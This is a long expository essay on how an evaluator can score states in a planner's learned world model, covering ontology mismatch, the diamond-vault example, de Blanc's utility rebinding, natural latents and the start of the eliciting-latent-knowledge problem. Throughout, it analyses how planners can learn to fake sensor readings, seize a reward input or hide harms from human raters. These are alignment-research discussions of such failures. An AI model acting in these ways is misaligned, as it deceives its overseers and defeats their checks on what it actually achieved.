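# How a separate evaluator can judge states in a planner's learned world model

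## The planner, the evaluator and the representation they may not share

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an agent's situation will change, given the agent's actions. An agent can use it to test plans before acting, by running candidate sequences of actions through the model until it finds one whose predicted future scores well. The scores come from an evaluator, which is often a separate component with separate training. The world model represents situations in a code that it learned during training and that no human designed, but people usually want the evaluator to score things like whether a diamond is still in its vault. If the evaluator does not share the world model's code, it may give high scores for something other than what its designers had in mind.

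The idea of an internal model is older than the machine-learning term. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world in their minds. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes an early machine version by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller was given a module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. The term is now used loosely, including for video generators and robot simulators. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, it often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor, which puts one kind of evaluator inside the world model. The problem is easier to see if the term covers only the transition function.

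### How the parts divide the work

An agent rarely sees its whole situation. It has a history of observations and actions, h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t). Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes the world model as two learned functions. The first compresses the history into a latent state, z_t = φ(h_t), which is a vector of numbers. The second gives the probability of the next latent state from the current one and an action, p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t). Training, rather than a designer, determines what the numbers stand for, and there may be no single number that tracks, for example, whether a door is open.

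Many world models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into a predicted observation such as a camera image. Oh explains in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) that an agent imagines a future by encoding its current observation, picking an action, sampling the next latent state, and repeating. The resulting sequence is called a rollout. The agent doesn't need the decoder for this, so it may compare thousands of futures without producing a picture or a sentence that a person could check.

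The planner is the part that uses the world model to find good actions. Some planners search afresh at every decision. Others use rollouts as practice material for a policy, a function from states to actions. Either way they need scores, and two kinds of evaluator commonly supply them. A reward model predicts how good a state or step is in itself. A critic predicts the total reward that will follow from a state, usually with later rewards counting for less:

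R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …, with γ slightly below 1.

In chess, a reward model could give 1 for checkmate and 0 for everything else. Most of the useful guidance would then come from a critic that gives high scores to positions from which checkmate is likely. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer, an agent that imagines 16 steps ahead and relies on a critic for everything after that. Dreamer's critic learns from rewards that the reward model predicts, so if the reward model scores the wrong thing, the critic will forecast the wrong thing, perhaps very accurately.

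Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed fixing part of the evaluator in advance. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) outlines his design, which combines a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" that training cannot alter with a trainable critic that predicts future values of that cost. Hard-wiring the cost keeps the goal from drifting, but it does not settle what the goal refers to. If the cost function's inputs are learned latent states, an engineer has to write the function before anyone knows what the numbers in those states will represent.

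Designers accept this difficulty because separating prediction from evaluation saves a great deal of work. Oh points out that an agent that learns only from rewards ties what it learns to one task and must start again when the reward function changes. A model of how the environment behaves can be reused. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) uses an architecture in which all tasks share one set of parameters for the dynamics, and each task adds its own "heads", small functions that take the latent state and return a reward, a value or an action.

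In robotics, this can save a lot of data. Wang, Yu and colleagues observe in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) that a bowl slides the same way whether the instruction was to put it on a shelf or to push it aside. They trained a world model for robot arms on broad data aimed at none of the test tasks, and used an existing vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, as the evaluator. Their method can work without any trial runs on the target task, while earlier methods needed thousands for each task to prepare these two components.

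Another reason is that people can judge a predicted outcome even when they can't follow the actions that lead to it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond by operating a vault's many actuators. Most of its possible action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but the person can still say whether the predicted outcome looks good. A model can learn to imitate those judgments, which can then guide a planner that is much better at planning than any human.

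These advantages are substantial, and designers seem unlikely to give them up. But the advantages depend on training the world model without reference to the goal, and nothing in such training makes the goal easy to express in terms of the latent state.

### Three kinds of mismatch

An ontology is the set of variables and categories in which a system describes the world. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the idea a mathematical form. A person's ontology takes a course of events ξ and returns, for each feature ω the person cares about, the strength λ_ω(ξ) with which that feature is present. If R_ω is how much the person likes the feature, the value of the whole course of events is

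G(ξ) = Σ_ω λ_ω(ξ) R_ω.

The planner's latent state is a different list of quantities from the one the evaluator uses. Ontology mismatch arises when the evaluator's goal uses variables that the latent state does not include.

Some mismatches are easy to resolve. In one example from Christiano and colleagues, a person thinks of a diamond as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor records what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. A short program can search the points for the diamond and return the right category. Christiano and colleagues worry more about cases in which the predictor's internal quantities are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts and may have no short explanation.

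The problem remains even when the goal is precisely defined. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, considers an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined precisely as carbon atoms, each covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. But an arbitrary program that predicts camera input well has no label on the part that represents carbon, and no general rule converts its internals into a count of diamonds. Arbital calls this the "unknown representation" problem.

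The repair depends on what has gone wrong. The latent state may lack the information the evaluator needs, or contain it in a form the evaluator cannot extract. The information may also be easy to extract, but the evaluator's training does not favor it over something else that always accompanied it.

World models lose information because they compress. Kim states as a proposition that a latent state can be sufficient for predicting observations and still discard distinctions that affect reward. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a copy so good that no observation will ever reveal the swap. A model trained only to predict observations doesn't need to distinguish the two situations, and may assign both the same latent state z. Any evaluator f then gives both the same score, f(z), whatever its size or training. If the two situations are equally common and the correct scores are 1 and 0, a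 score of 0.5 for both gives the smallest mean squared error.

In less contrived cases, information is lost because the model has limited capacity. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a model of camera images that uses its capacity on background pixels, because predicting those reliably lowers the average error, and neglects small moving objects that matter for control. The training method that LeCun favours lets the encoder drop information that is hard to predict. This is sensible for his example, the exact position of leaves beside a road, but less so when the unpredictable detail matters. In principle, these losses are avoidable. Kim notes that a model that kept the exact probability of every hidden state, given the history, would suffice for any reward defined on those states. Practical world models only approximate these probabilities.

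The clearest demonstration that information can be present in another form comes from OthelloGPT, a network that is not part of a planning agent. It learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without receiving the board as input. To find out what a network represents, researchers train a readout, a small function that extracts one quantity from the latent state. A linear readout, which can only take weighted sums, identified squares as black, white or empty with at most 75% accuracy. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the categories to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was, and the accuracy of a linear readout rose above 99% in the later layers.

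The colour of an occupied square is the product mt, where m is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and t is 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. No weighted sum of m and t equals this product, so a linear evaluator with the goal "more black discs" would have scored many positions wrongly. A small non-linear readout can multiply, and one recovered the colours with up to 98.7% accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the relative code. When they added the "mine" or "yours" vector to its internal state, its predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The code is probably not unique to this network, since *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found linear board representations even in a network with a single layer.

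The remaining kind of mismatch is harder to notice because a readout test would not detect it. Lang and Forré describe an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers mistook this for a grasp and gave positive feedback. The feedback alone therefore could not distinguish real grasps from apparent ones.

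### The vault example worked through

Two variables are enough to show the difficulty exactly. Let d = 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 if it is not, and let c = 1 if the camera shows a diamond and 0 if it does not. The planner's latent state holds neither variable directly. It holds their sum and difference, scaled:

z1 = (d + c)/√2 and z2 = (d − c)/√2.

The diamond's state can still be recovered exactly as a weighted sum, d = (z1 + z2)/√2. Suppose the evaluator has a linear score, V = w·z1 + v·z2, and is trained to output 1 when the diamond is safe and 0 when it is gone, using only situations in which the camera is accurate. In those situations d = c, so z2 is always 0, and z1 is √2 when the diamond is safe and 0 when it is gone. The evaluator then fits every example perfectly if w = 1/√2, whatever the value of v, because v is always multiplied by zero.

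Then comes a theft with a faked picture: d = 0 and c = 1. Now z1 = 1/√2 and z2 = −1/√2, and the score is

V = 0.5 − 0.707v.

| Weight v | Score for the theft | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.707 | 0 | the diamond |
| 0 | 0.5 | half the diamond, half the picture |
| −0.707 | 1 | the picture |

In terms of the original variables, the score is V = (0.5 + 0.707v)·d + (0.5 − 0.707v)·c. Training fixed the sum of the two weights at 1 but left the split between diamond and picture open, so a perfect fit to the training data is no evidence about which of them the evaluator values.

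This gap affects which plan the planner chooses. Suppose a real attempt to guard the diamond succeeds with probability p, failure leaves the vault visibly empty, and faking the picture always works. Guarding then has an expected score of p, and faking scores 0.5 − 0.707v. If v = 0, a planner that picks the plan with the higher expected score will fake the picture whenever p is below 0.5, even if it has no motive to deceive anyone.

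In this linear case, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, never changes v, because z2 is zero in every example. If the weights start at zero, as Hafner and colleagues set them in the last layer of Dreamer's reward model and critic, v stays at zero and the theft scores 0.5. That score also depends on how the planner stores d and c. If the latent state held d and 10c instead, with the picture in larger numbers, gradient descent from zero would arrive at V = (d + 100c)/101, and the faked picture would score 0.99. A world model trained to predict camera images might well represent the picture more strongly than the diamond. The evaluator would then measure the picture, even with no errors in its training data and full access to the planner's code.

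One correctly labelled theft would be enough to determine v here, since a score of 0 for d = 0 and c = 1 forces v to be 0.707. Real training data will usually contain some cases where appearance and fact differ, which is reason for hope. But if someone labels the theft from the camera image, they will write 1, which forces v to be −0.707 and trains the evaluator to score the image.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that feedback leaves open every change to the feature weights that would not have altered any verdict. In the vault, a person who has only ever believed "diamond and picture" or "neither" would give the same verdicts if some value moved from one feature to the other, so the undetermined part of the goal is any multiple of d − c, which is z2 again. The ambiguity disappears if the person's beliefs about what they observe vary enough to span all the combinations of features that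 can occur, or if something rules out the alternatives beforehand, such as knowing that pictures are worth nothing. Both remedies assume a good account of the person's features and beliefs, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that in practice nobody can specify these exactly.

The vault example also shows a conflict between repairs, because a more flexible evaluator can use more of the latent state but leaves more of the goal undetermined. Flexibility helps when information is present in an awkward form, as with the Othello colours. But after the same training that left the linear evaluator with one free weight, an evaluator that can compute any function of d and c has two free scores, one for a faked picture and one for a diamond the camera misses.

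### Four ways to connect an evaluator

An evaluator can get at the planner's predictions through four kinds of interface.

- It can be a readout on the planner's latent state, taking the vector z itself as input, as the reward model and critic in Dreamer do. Everything the latent state contains is then within reach, and training has to pick out the right part.
- The world model can decode its prediction into images or text, which a separate evaluator then judges. Wang and colleagues do this with imagined video, and they warn that the policy may find rollouts that look plausible, misrepresent the physics and still pass as successes. In the vault, a decoded camera image carries c and leaves d behind.
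- A learned function can translate the planner's representation into the evaluator's variables, so that the evaluator scores states in its own terms. Lang and Forré analyse linear translations of this sort between two sets of features.
- The evaluator can rely on a reporter, a model trained to answer questions about the world from the planner's latent state. Christiano and colleagues distinguish a direct translator, which says what the latent state implies, from a human simulator, which says what a person would conclude from the visible evidence.

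These categories overlap. A readout that extracts d is in effect a reporter for a single question, and a decoder that produces text is close to a translator.

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether any of these interfaces can be trusted. Formal results and worst-case arguments show what good performance in training cannot guarantee. Experiments on world-model agents measure how well evaluators perform when they read learned states or judge decoded ones, and experiments on language models test whether readouts recover what a network represents. Brains face a version of the same problem because animals must both predict outcomes and value them. Theories of valuation propose that some brain regions use a shared representation for both, and lesion, recording and imaging studies in animals and people test those theories.

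## Formal results on carrying a goal into a different world model

The diamond maximizer is a hypothetical agent that tries to make as much diamond as possible, in a thought experiment that assumes away nearly every practical difficulty of building it. The agent has unlimited computing power, nothing can tamper with its hardware, and it has no other agents to deal with. Its goal is also precisely defined, but Arbital still treats writing its program as an open problem. If nobody can write a program for diamond, it seems unlikely that anybody could write one for the more complicated things people care about.

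One obstacle is an unknown representation, meaning that nothing in the agent's model is labeled as carbon. Arbital distinguishes this from an "unknown substrate", where the designers don't know what the universe is ultimately made of and so can't be sure what a carbon atom is. Better physics would help with the unknown substrate, but it wouldn't help the designers find carbon in the agent's model.

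### Why a reward input avoids the problem without solving it

The standard mathematical example of an agent with unlimited computing power is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every computable hypothesis h about how its actions lead to its future inputs. One of those inputs is a reward, a number that arrives on its own channel. Roughly, the score of a plan a is

V(a) = Σ_h P(h) · E_h[r_1 + r_2 + … | a],

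where P(h) is the current probability of the hypothesis and E_h is the average total reward under it. The hypotheses may describe the world in countless incompatible codes. But each one has to output its reward prediction in the same format, so AIXI can compare plans without looking inside any of them. A designer who wanted diamond instead would have to replace the rewards with the amount of diamond that exists according to h, which brings back the unknown representation.

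AIXI escapes ontology mismatch only because its goal concerns one of its own inputs. An agent whose goal is to receive pictures of diamonds from a webcam can do well by building a machine that takes over the webcam. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) rejects reward-based goals for much the same reason. He argues that people build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change.

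Arbital also considers fixing the representation in advance. Suppose the designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and allow the agent only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. Carbon is object type 6, and each atom comes with a list of its bonds. A short program can then measure diamond by counting the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. But the real universe is quantum-mechanical. Once the agent has seen the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. It will then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside that imaginary computer, with unpredictable results.

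A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding". It is difficult partly because the old goal may not cover new cases. A carbon-14 atom forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, and a goal written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't determine whether it counts. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which learning more about brains wouldn't settle by itself.

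One commenter on the article objects that the diamond example is so easy that it tempts people to write goals by hand, which won't work for real systems. The commenter argues that whatever process first taught an agent what "programmer" means could teach it again after a change in physics. This seems right, but relearning helps less when only the agent's representation changes, because labelled examples can leave the goal undetermined, as in the vault example. Arbital also predicts that changes in representation will cause trouble first, because an agent will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

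### The pointers problem

The diamond example takes the designers' concept of diamond for granted. But people's world models are learned too, and Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values are functions of the latent variables in those models. People care about trees, cars and other people, none of which is raw sense data. An idealized person picks the action a with the highest expected utility, E[u(Λ) | a], where Λ stands for the latent variables in that person's model. The expectation must be computed in the same model, because Λ may not be defined outside it.

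But people want more than a high estimate. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and a comforting false report would not fulfil that hope. The utility depends on the friend's actual life, even if the person never learns anything about it. Wentworth's problem is to work out what Λ corresponds to in the world, or in another world model, so that an AI could aim at that rather than at the estimate. Some latent variables probably correspond to nothing. For example, a person may value the happiness of ghosts, and no fact about the world would satisfy that value.

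This leads to several familiar failures. An AI might ask people to rank possible worlds from pictures. They would rank a world low if the pictures showed mass graves, but they wouldn't notice killings that the pictures left out, so the AI could learn that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. If it asked them to rank its actions instead, they would have to predict the consequences, and their model might not include some of the actions, just as a premodern thinker's wouldn't include genetic engineering. Observing people's choices also falls short, because choices depend only on estimates of Λ and don't show how much a person values the happiness of strangers whom those choices don't affect.

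An AI that plans with the human's model therefore inherits its errors, but one that plans with a better model may lack the variables that u is defined on. Wentworth thinks this problem is solvable for at least some latent variables. For example, "tree" seems to refer to a pattern that repeats all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model could recognize the pattern.

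### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc published a candidate formula for utility rebinding in 2011, which he called ad hoc, although Arbital's later article describes the problem as having none. His agent replaces an old model O_0, in which its designers wrote the goal, with a new model O_1. The same mathematics applies if O_0 is an evaluator's model and O_1 is a planner's.

Each model is a finite-state machine with hidden states. At each step, the machine takes in an action x, moves probabilistically to a new state, and outputs an observation. A matrix T^x gives the transition probabilities, with one column per starting state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models use the same actions and observations because these depend on the agent's body, not its theories.

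De Blanc looks for two maps between the models. The map φ takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and ψ goes the other way. (He writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.) If the two models had identical structure, φ would simply pair up the matching states. Otherwise it should come as close to that as possible, and the test of closeness is whether each model can simulate the other. To predict what action x does to a new state, translate the state into the old model with φ, apply T_0^x there, and translate the result back with ψ. The answer should be close to what T_1^x gives directly. Simulating the old model inside the new one should work as well, and translated states should produce the right observations. The procedure chooses φ and ψ to minimize

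Σ_x D(T_1^x ‖ ψ T_0^x φ) + D(A_1 ‖ A_0 φ) + Σ_x D(T_0^x ‖ φ T_1^x ψ) + D(A_0 ‖ A_1 ψ).

Here D adds up, column by column, the Kullback-Leibler divergence Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i), a measure of how badly the probabilities q approximate the true probabilities p. When the true outcome is certain, the divergence is −ln q, where q is the probability that the approximation gives to that outcome. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the two observation terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows his description in words.)

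Once φ is fixed, the goal carries over as an average. The utility of a new state s is

U_1(s) = Σ_{s'} φ(s' | s) · U_0(s'),

the mean utility of the old states to which it maps.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A hill-climbing program, which makes small changes and keeps those that improve the score, started from random maps and found several local optima. The best of ten runs gave the map below. The last column, which is not in de Blanc's paper, applies this map to a different goal.

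| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, this gives the intuitive answer that the agent should still go to the right end. The ends are easy because each produces an observation that no other cell produces. The result for the middle is much less satisfactory, because if the goal had been the second cell from the left, the new middle cell would be worth about half as much as the goal, and nothing in that goal supports this number.

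The simulations are also less accurate than the map suggests. An agent in new cell 2 that moves right should arrive in new cell 3. The map φ sends new cell 2 to old cell 2, the old model moves it to old cell 3, and ψ sends that to new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and to the correct new cell 3 with probability only 0.283. This one prediction adds −ln 0.283, or about 1.26, to the total. The new middle cell comes back as itself with probability 0.276 when translated into the other model and back, so De Blanc's remark that this round trip nearly recovers a state is generous for that cell.

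A smaller case shows how arbitrary the numbers can be. Suppose the old model distinguishes a real diamond from a perfect copy, with utility 1 and 0, and the new model merges the two because no observation could separate them. Let r be the weight that φ gives to "real" for the merged state, which is then also the utility of that state. An action that changes nothing adds −ln r − ln(1 − r) to the quantity minimized, an action that replaces the real diamond with a copy adds −2 ln(1 − r), and all the other terms are zero. If the agent has one action of each type, the minimum is at r = 1/4. If it has a second action that changes nothing, such as "look around" in addition to "wait", the minimum moves to r = 1/3, so the extra action makes the merged state more valuable. The calculation does not include the probability that the diamond has been replaced, which is what should matter.

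De Blanc acknowledges that the method is impractical for large models. A latent state of only 100 binary numbers has 2^100 possible values, and each matrix would need a column for every one. He also leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors change, when the models use time steps of different lengths, or when states are continuous, as they are in most learned world models. His paper is most useful as a precise statement of the task. It also shows that matching two models' structures is different from preserving what someone valued in one of them.

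### When a translation must exist

De Blanc's procedure returns a map even when no good one exists. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a variable in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the variables in another. An earlier post, *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), links this question to the pointers problem, because if human values take latent variables as inputs, it helps to know which of those variables other minds must have.

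Let E be a latent variable in the evaluator's model and Z the latent state in the planner's. Both models predict two observables, X_1 and X_2, which could be two photographs, two regions of space or two moments in time. The models must give the same probability to every combination of values of X_1 and X_2, but they may explain those values in completely different ways.

- A latent variable *mediates* between X_1 and X_2 if they are independent once its value is known: P(X_1, X_2 | Z) = P(X_1 | Z) · P(X_2 | Z). Everything that the observables have in common goes through Z. For repeated rolls of a loaded die, the bias of the die is a mediator.
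- A latent variable is *redundant* over X_1 and X_2 if each of them alone is enough to work it out: E = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2). If the observables are small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant, because any patch reveals it.

A natural latent is a variable with both properties. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk provides almost no information about a distant chunk.

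The main theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. To prove the exact case, suppose Z mediates and E is redundant, and fix Z at some value z. Then X_1 and X_2 are independent, so f_1(X_1) and f_2(X_2) are too. But both equal E, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. (If each were 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, they would disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is zero only when q is 0 or 1.) So E has only one possible value for each value of Z, which makes E a function of Z.

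Therefore, if the evaluator's variable E is natural, any planner whose latent state mediates between the same observables has enough information to compute E. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose E mediates, and we want a guarantee that it is a function of the planner's latent state whichever mediator the planner uses. The planner could use X_1 itself, which is a mediator because nothing about X_1 remains uncertain once it is known, or it could use X_2. The guarantee therefore requires E to be a function of X_1 alone and also of X_2 alone, which is redundancy. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds if and only if E is a natural latent.

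A variable that isn't natural may still be a function of the latent state that a particular planner has learned. The converse only rules out guaranteeing this in advance for every possible planner.

In practice, variables are rarely exactly redundant, so the theorem also has a version that allows for errors, measured in bits of entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is, and a fair coin toss has one bit. If the mediation error is ε_med and each observable leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about E, then Z leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits.

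Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly, because the two batches are independent once it is known. The first median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it completely and the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it on average, almost all from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since only one batch leaves any uncertainty, a more careful calculation halves the bound to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bounds are reasonably tight here. They get looser as the number of observables grows,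 so it is better to treat the flips as two large batches than as 2,000 separate observables.

The result is encouraging for world models. If a latent state is sufficient for prediction, it mediates between past and future, meaning that future observations are independent of past ones given the latent state and the agent's actions. Training a world model to predict well pushes its latent state towards this condition. If it does mediate, any quantity that an observer could work out from the past alone, and also from the future alone, must be recoverable from the latent state.

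### Whether the diamond is a natural latent

The vault example shows how much depends on the choice of observables. Let X_1 and X_2 be the camera's images in the morning and in the evening, and suppose that the two always match. The planner's model includes both the diamond and the image. The person's model leaves out faked images and has only one variable, "the diamond is in the vault", which always matches what the images show. As long as the person and the planner agree on how often the images show a diamond, every condition of the theorem holds exactly. The person's variable mediates between the two images and can be determined from either one, so it must be a function of the planner's latent state.

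The guaranteed translation of "the diamond is in the vault" is a function of the planner's latent state, but it depends on that state only through the image. If the diamond is stolen and the image is faked, the translation still comes out true. This is mathematically correct, because within the person's model the variable never meant anything beyond its relation to the two images. But the person would say that they had meant the diamond. This is the pointers problem again, and even a perfect translation does not solve it.

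The theorem's bound can be worthless even when the person is better informed. Suppose both models agree that the diamond is safe and visible 98% of the time, that a visible theft has happened 1% of the time, and that a theft with a faked picture has happened the other 1%. Each image now leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the diamond, which looks small and is not much more than in the coin example. The theorem then guarantees that the planner's latent state leaves at most 0.16 bits. But the uncertainty about the diamond is only 0.14 bits before anyone looks at anything, so every latent state satisfies the bound, including one that records only the picture.

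Entropy is an average, so rare cases contribute little to it. This is a serious weakness for an evaluator, because a planner that searches for high scores may seek out exactly the cases where the translation is wrong. An error of 0.08 bits matters much more if it comes from successful thefts than if it comes from nearly fair coins, where it is harmless.

The natural-latent approach has a good answer to this, which is to pick different observables. The theorem doesn't require X_1 and X_2 to be sensor readings. In the gas example, they are the physical states of two chunks of gas. If they were the physical states of the two halves of the stone, each half would reveal that it was diamond, and "diamond" would plausibly be a natural latent over them. A faked picture would make no difference. However, the evaluator and the planner must now agree on the probabilities of states of the stone, so each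 must already have some way of referring to the stone and its parts. This is still an ontology problem, and although it may be easier at this lower level, the theorem doesn't solve it.

Agreement on the observables is also a strong assumption. The approximate version of the theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but still requires the two models to make identical predictions about X_1 and X_2. One reason to want a powerful planner is that it predicts better than people do. Agreement is most plausible in ordinary situations that people already understand well, where they need the planner's knowledge least.

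A natural latent also may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if the two observables are independent given some quantity that each of them determines exactly. Many hidden variables fail this test because a few measurements don't pin them down. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) examines the common factor model, which explains many measured variables by a few hidden ones, and treats it as a minimal version of deep generative networks. Even when the number of factors is known and their rotation is settled, the factors remain partly indeterminate. In the simplest case, with one factor of variance 1 and measurements that each add independent noise of variance 1, the factor's remaining variance after n measurements is 1/(n + 1). One measurement halves the variance, and reducing it to a hundredth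 takes 99. Natural latents are therefore most likely for things that leave a lot of evidence in many places. A fact with a single trace, such as an unspoken thought or an entry in one notebook, is a poor candidate however much someone cares about it.

### Replies and later results

Some of the later work concerns a weaker definition, the "stochastic" natural latent, under which the latent and the two observed variables each only have to mediate between the other two. Suppose temperature determines whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples, with the same threshold for both. The mirror and the skin then give the same information about the temperature, but neither reveals its exact value, so temperature is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. Stochastic natural latents are easier to look for in data, but they don't carry the translation guarantee. The question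 was whether an approximate stochastic natural latent always comes with an approximate deterministic one, such as "above or below the threshold".

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) offered a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, but one step was invalid. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) reported counterexamples in which the error of that step had no upper limit, together with numerical evidence that the conjecture was still true. A new proof followed in August 2026. The translation theorems do not depend on this result, because they use the deterministic definition.

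Robert Adragna has raised a different worry, that any dataset contains a huge number of natural latents. The dogs in a collection all have "dog" in common, but the three-legged grey ones share something more, and so does every other subset. The theorem partly answers which of these a trained system would learn, since a planner that fully accounts for what two observables have in common must capture any natural latent over them. But a planner with limited capacity may not account for everything, and the theorem doesn't determine what such a planner will leave out, or which of the many latents a person's word refers to.

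*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes this literature for having too few worked examples and for tying its mathematics only loosely to real concepts. The criticism seems fair, because Wentworth and Lorell do calculations only for the coin and discuss the gas and the die without formal analysis.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which *Condensation* (2025) presents to a wider audience, has similar aims but handles many latent variables at once. Each latent variable is assigned to the set of observables it contributes to, so a model can have one variable for a cluster of objects and another for a group of clusters. If two models organize their information with perfect efficiency, they will agree on each variable taken together with the more general ones above it. The exact result still requires each observable on its own to reveal all the latent variables that contribute to it,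 so it is no better suited to facts that leave little evidence.

Another line of work relies on contrast instead of repetition. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, a 2025 conference paper, proves that a learner can identify hidden concepts by comparing sufficiently diverse classes of observations, without assuming what form the concepts take. If the classes are only partly diverse enough, the learner can still identify some of the concepts. For a vault, this would mean collecting cases in which the picture misrepresents whether the diamond is there, which the linear evaluator also needed.

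When all its conditions hold, the natural-latent theorem shows that E = g(Z) for some function g, but it doesn't limit how complicated g can be. For example, a latent state could contain the product of two large primes. The product determines both primes, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from it on an ordinary computer. Training can also fail to find a simple g, as it did with the linear evaluator in the vault.

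Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions, not theorems, for why learned systems might converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so using it would help a system that must make its predictions through a narrow channel. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so tracking it would help a system that has to cope with the loss of individual inputs. If these intuitions are right, the planner's latent state is more likely to contain something useful in an accessible form, but the evaluator still has to learn which part of that state to score.

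## The worst-case argument about eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues asked whether any training method could guarantee that an evaluator finds the right part of the planner's latent state. They called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. The goal is to train a model to report facts that its internal state reflects but that people can't see on camera. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published their report, later offered prizes for solutions and found a counterexample to every main family of proposals it received.

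### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

In the vault example, the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people, and some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor's latent state must reflect the tampering in some way, because otherwise it couldn't predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond after the real one is gone.

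The reporter is an extra head on the predictor that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can't answer these questions reliably for the most sophisticated plans. Christiano and colleagues therefore start with a simple strategy of letting a weak AI operate the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and obvious, and training the reporter on people's answers about those cases. They hope the reporter will still answer honestly when the plans are too complicated for people to follow.

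To test this hope, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor's state and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

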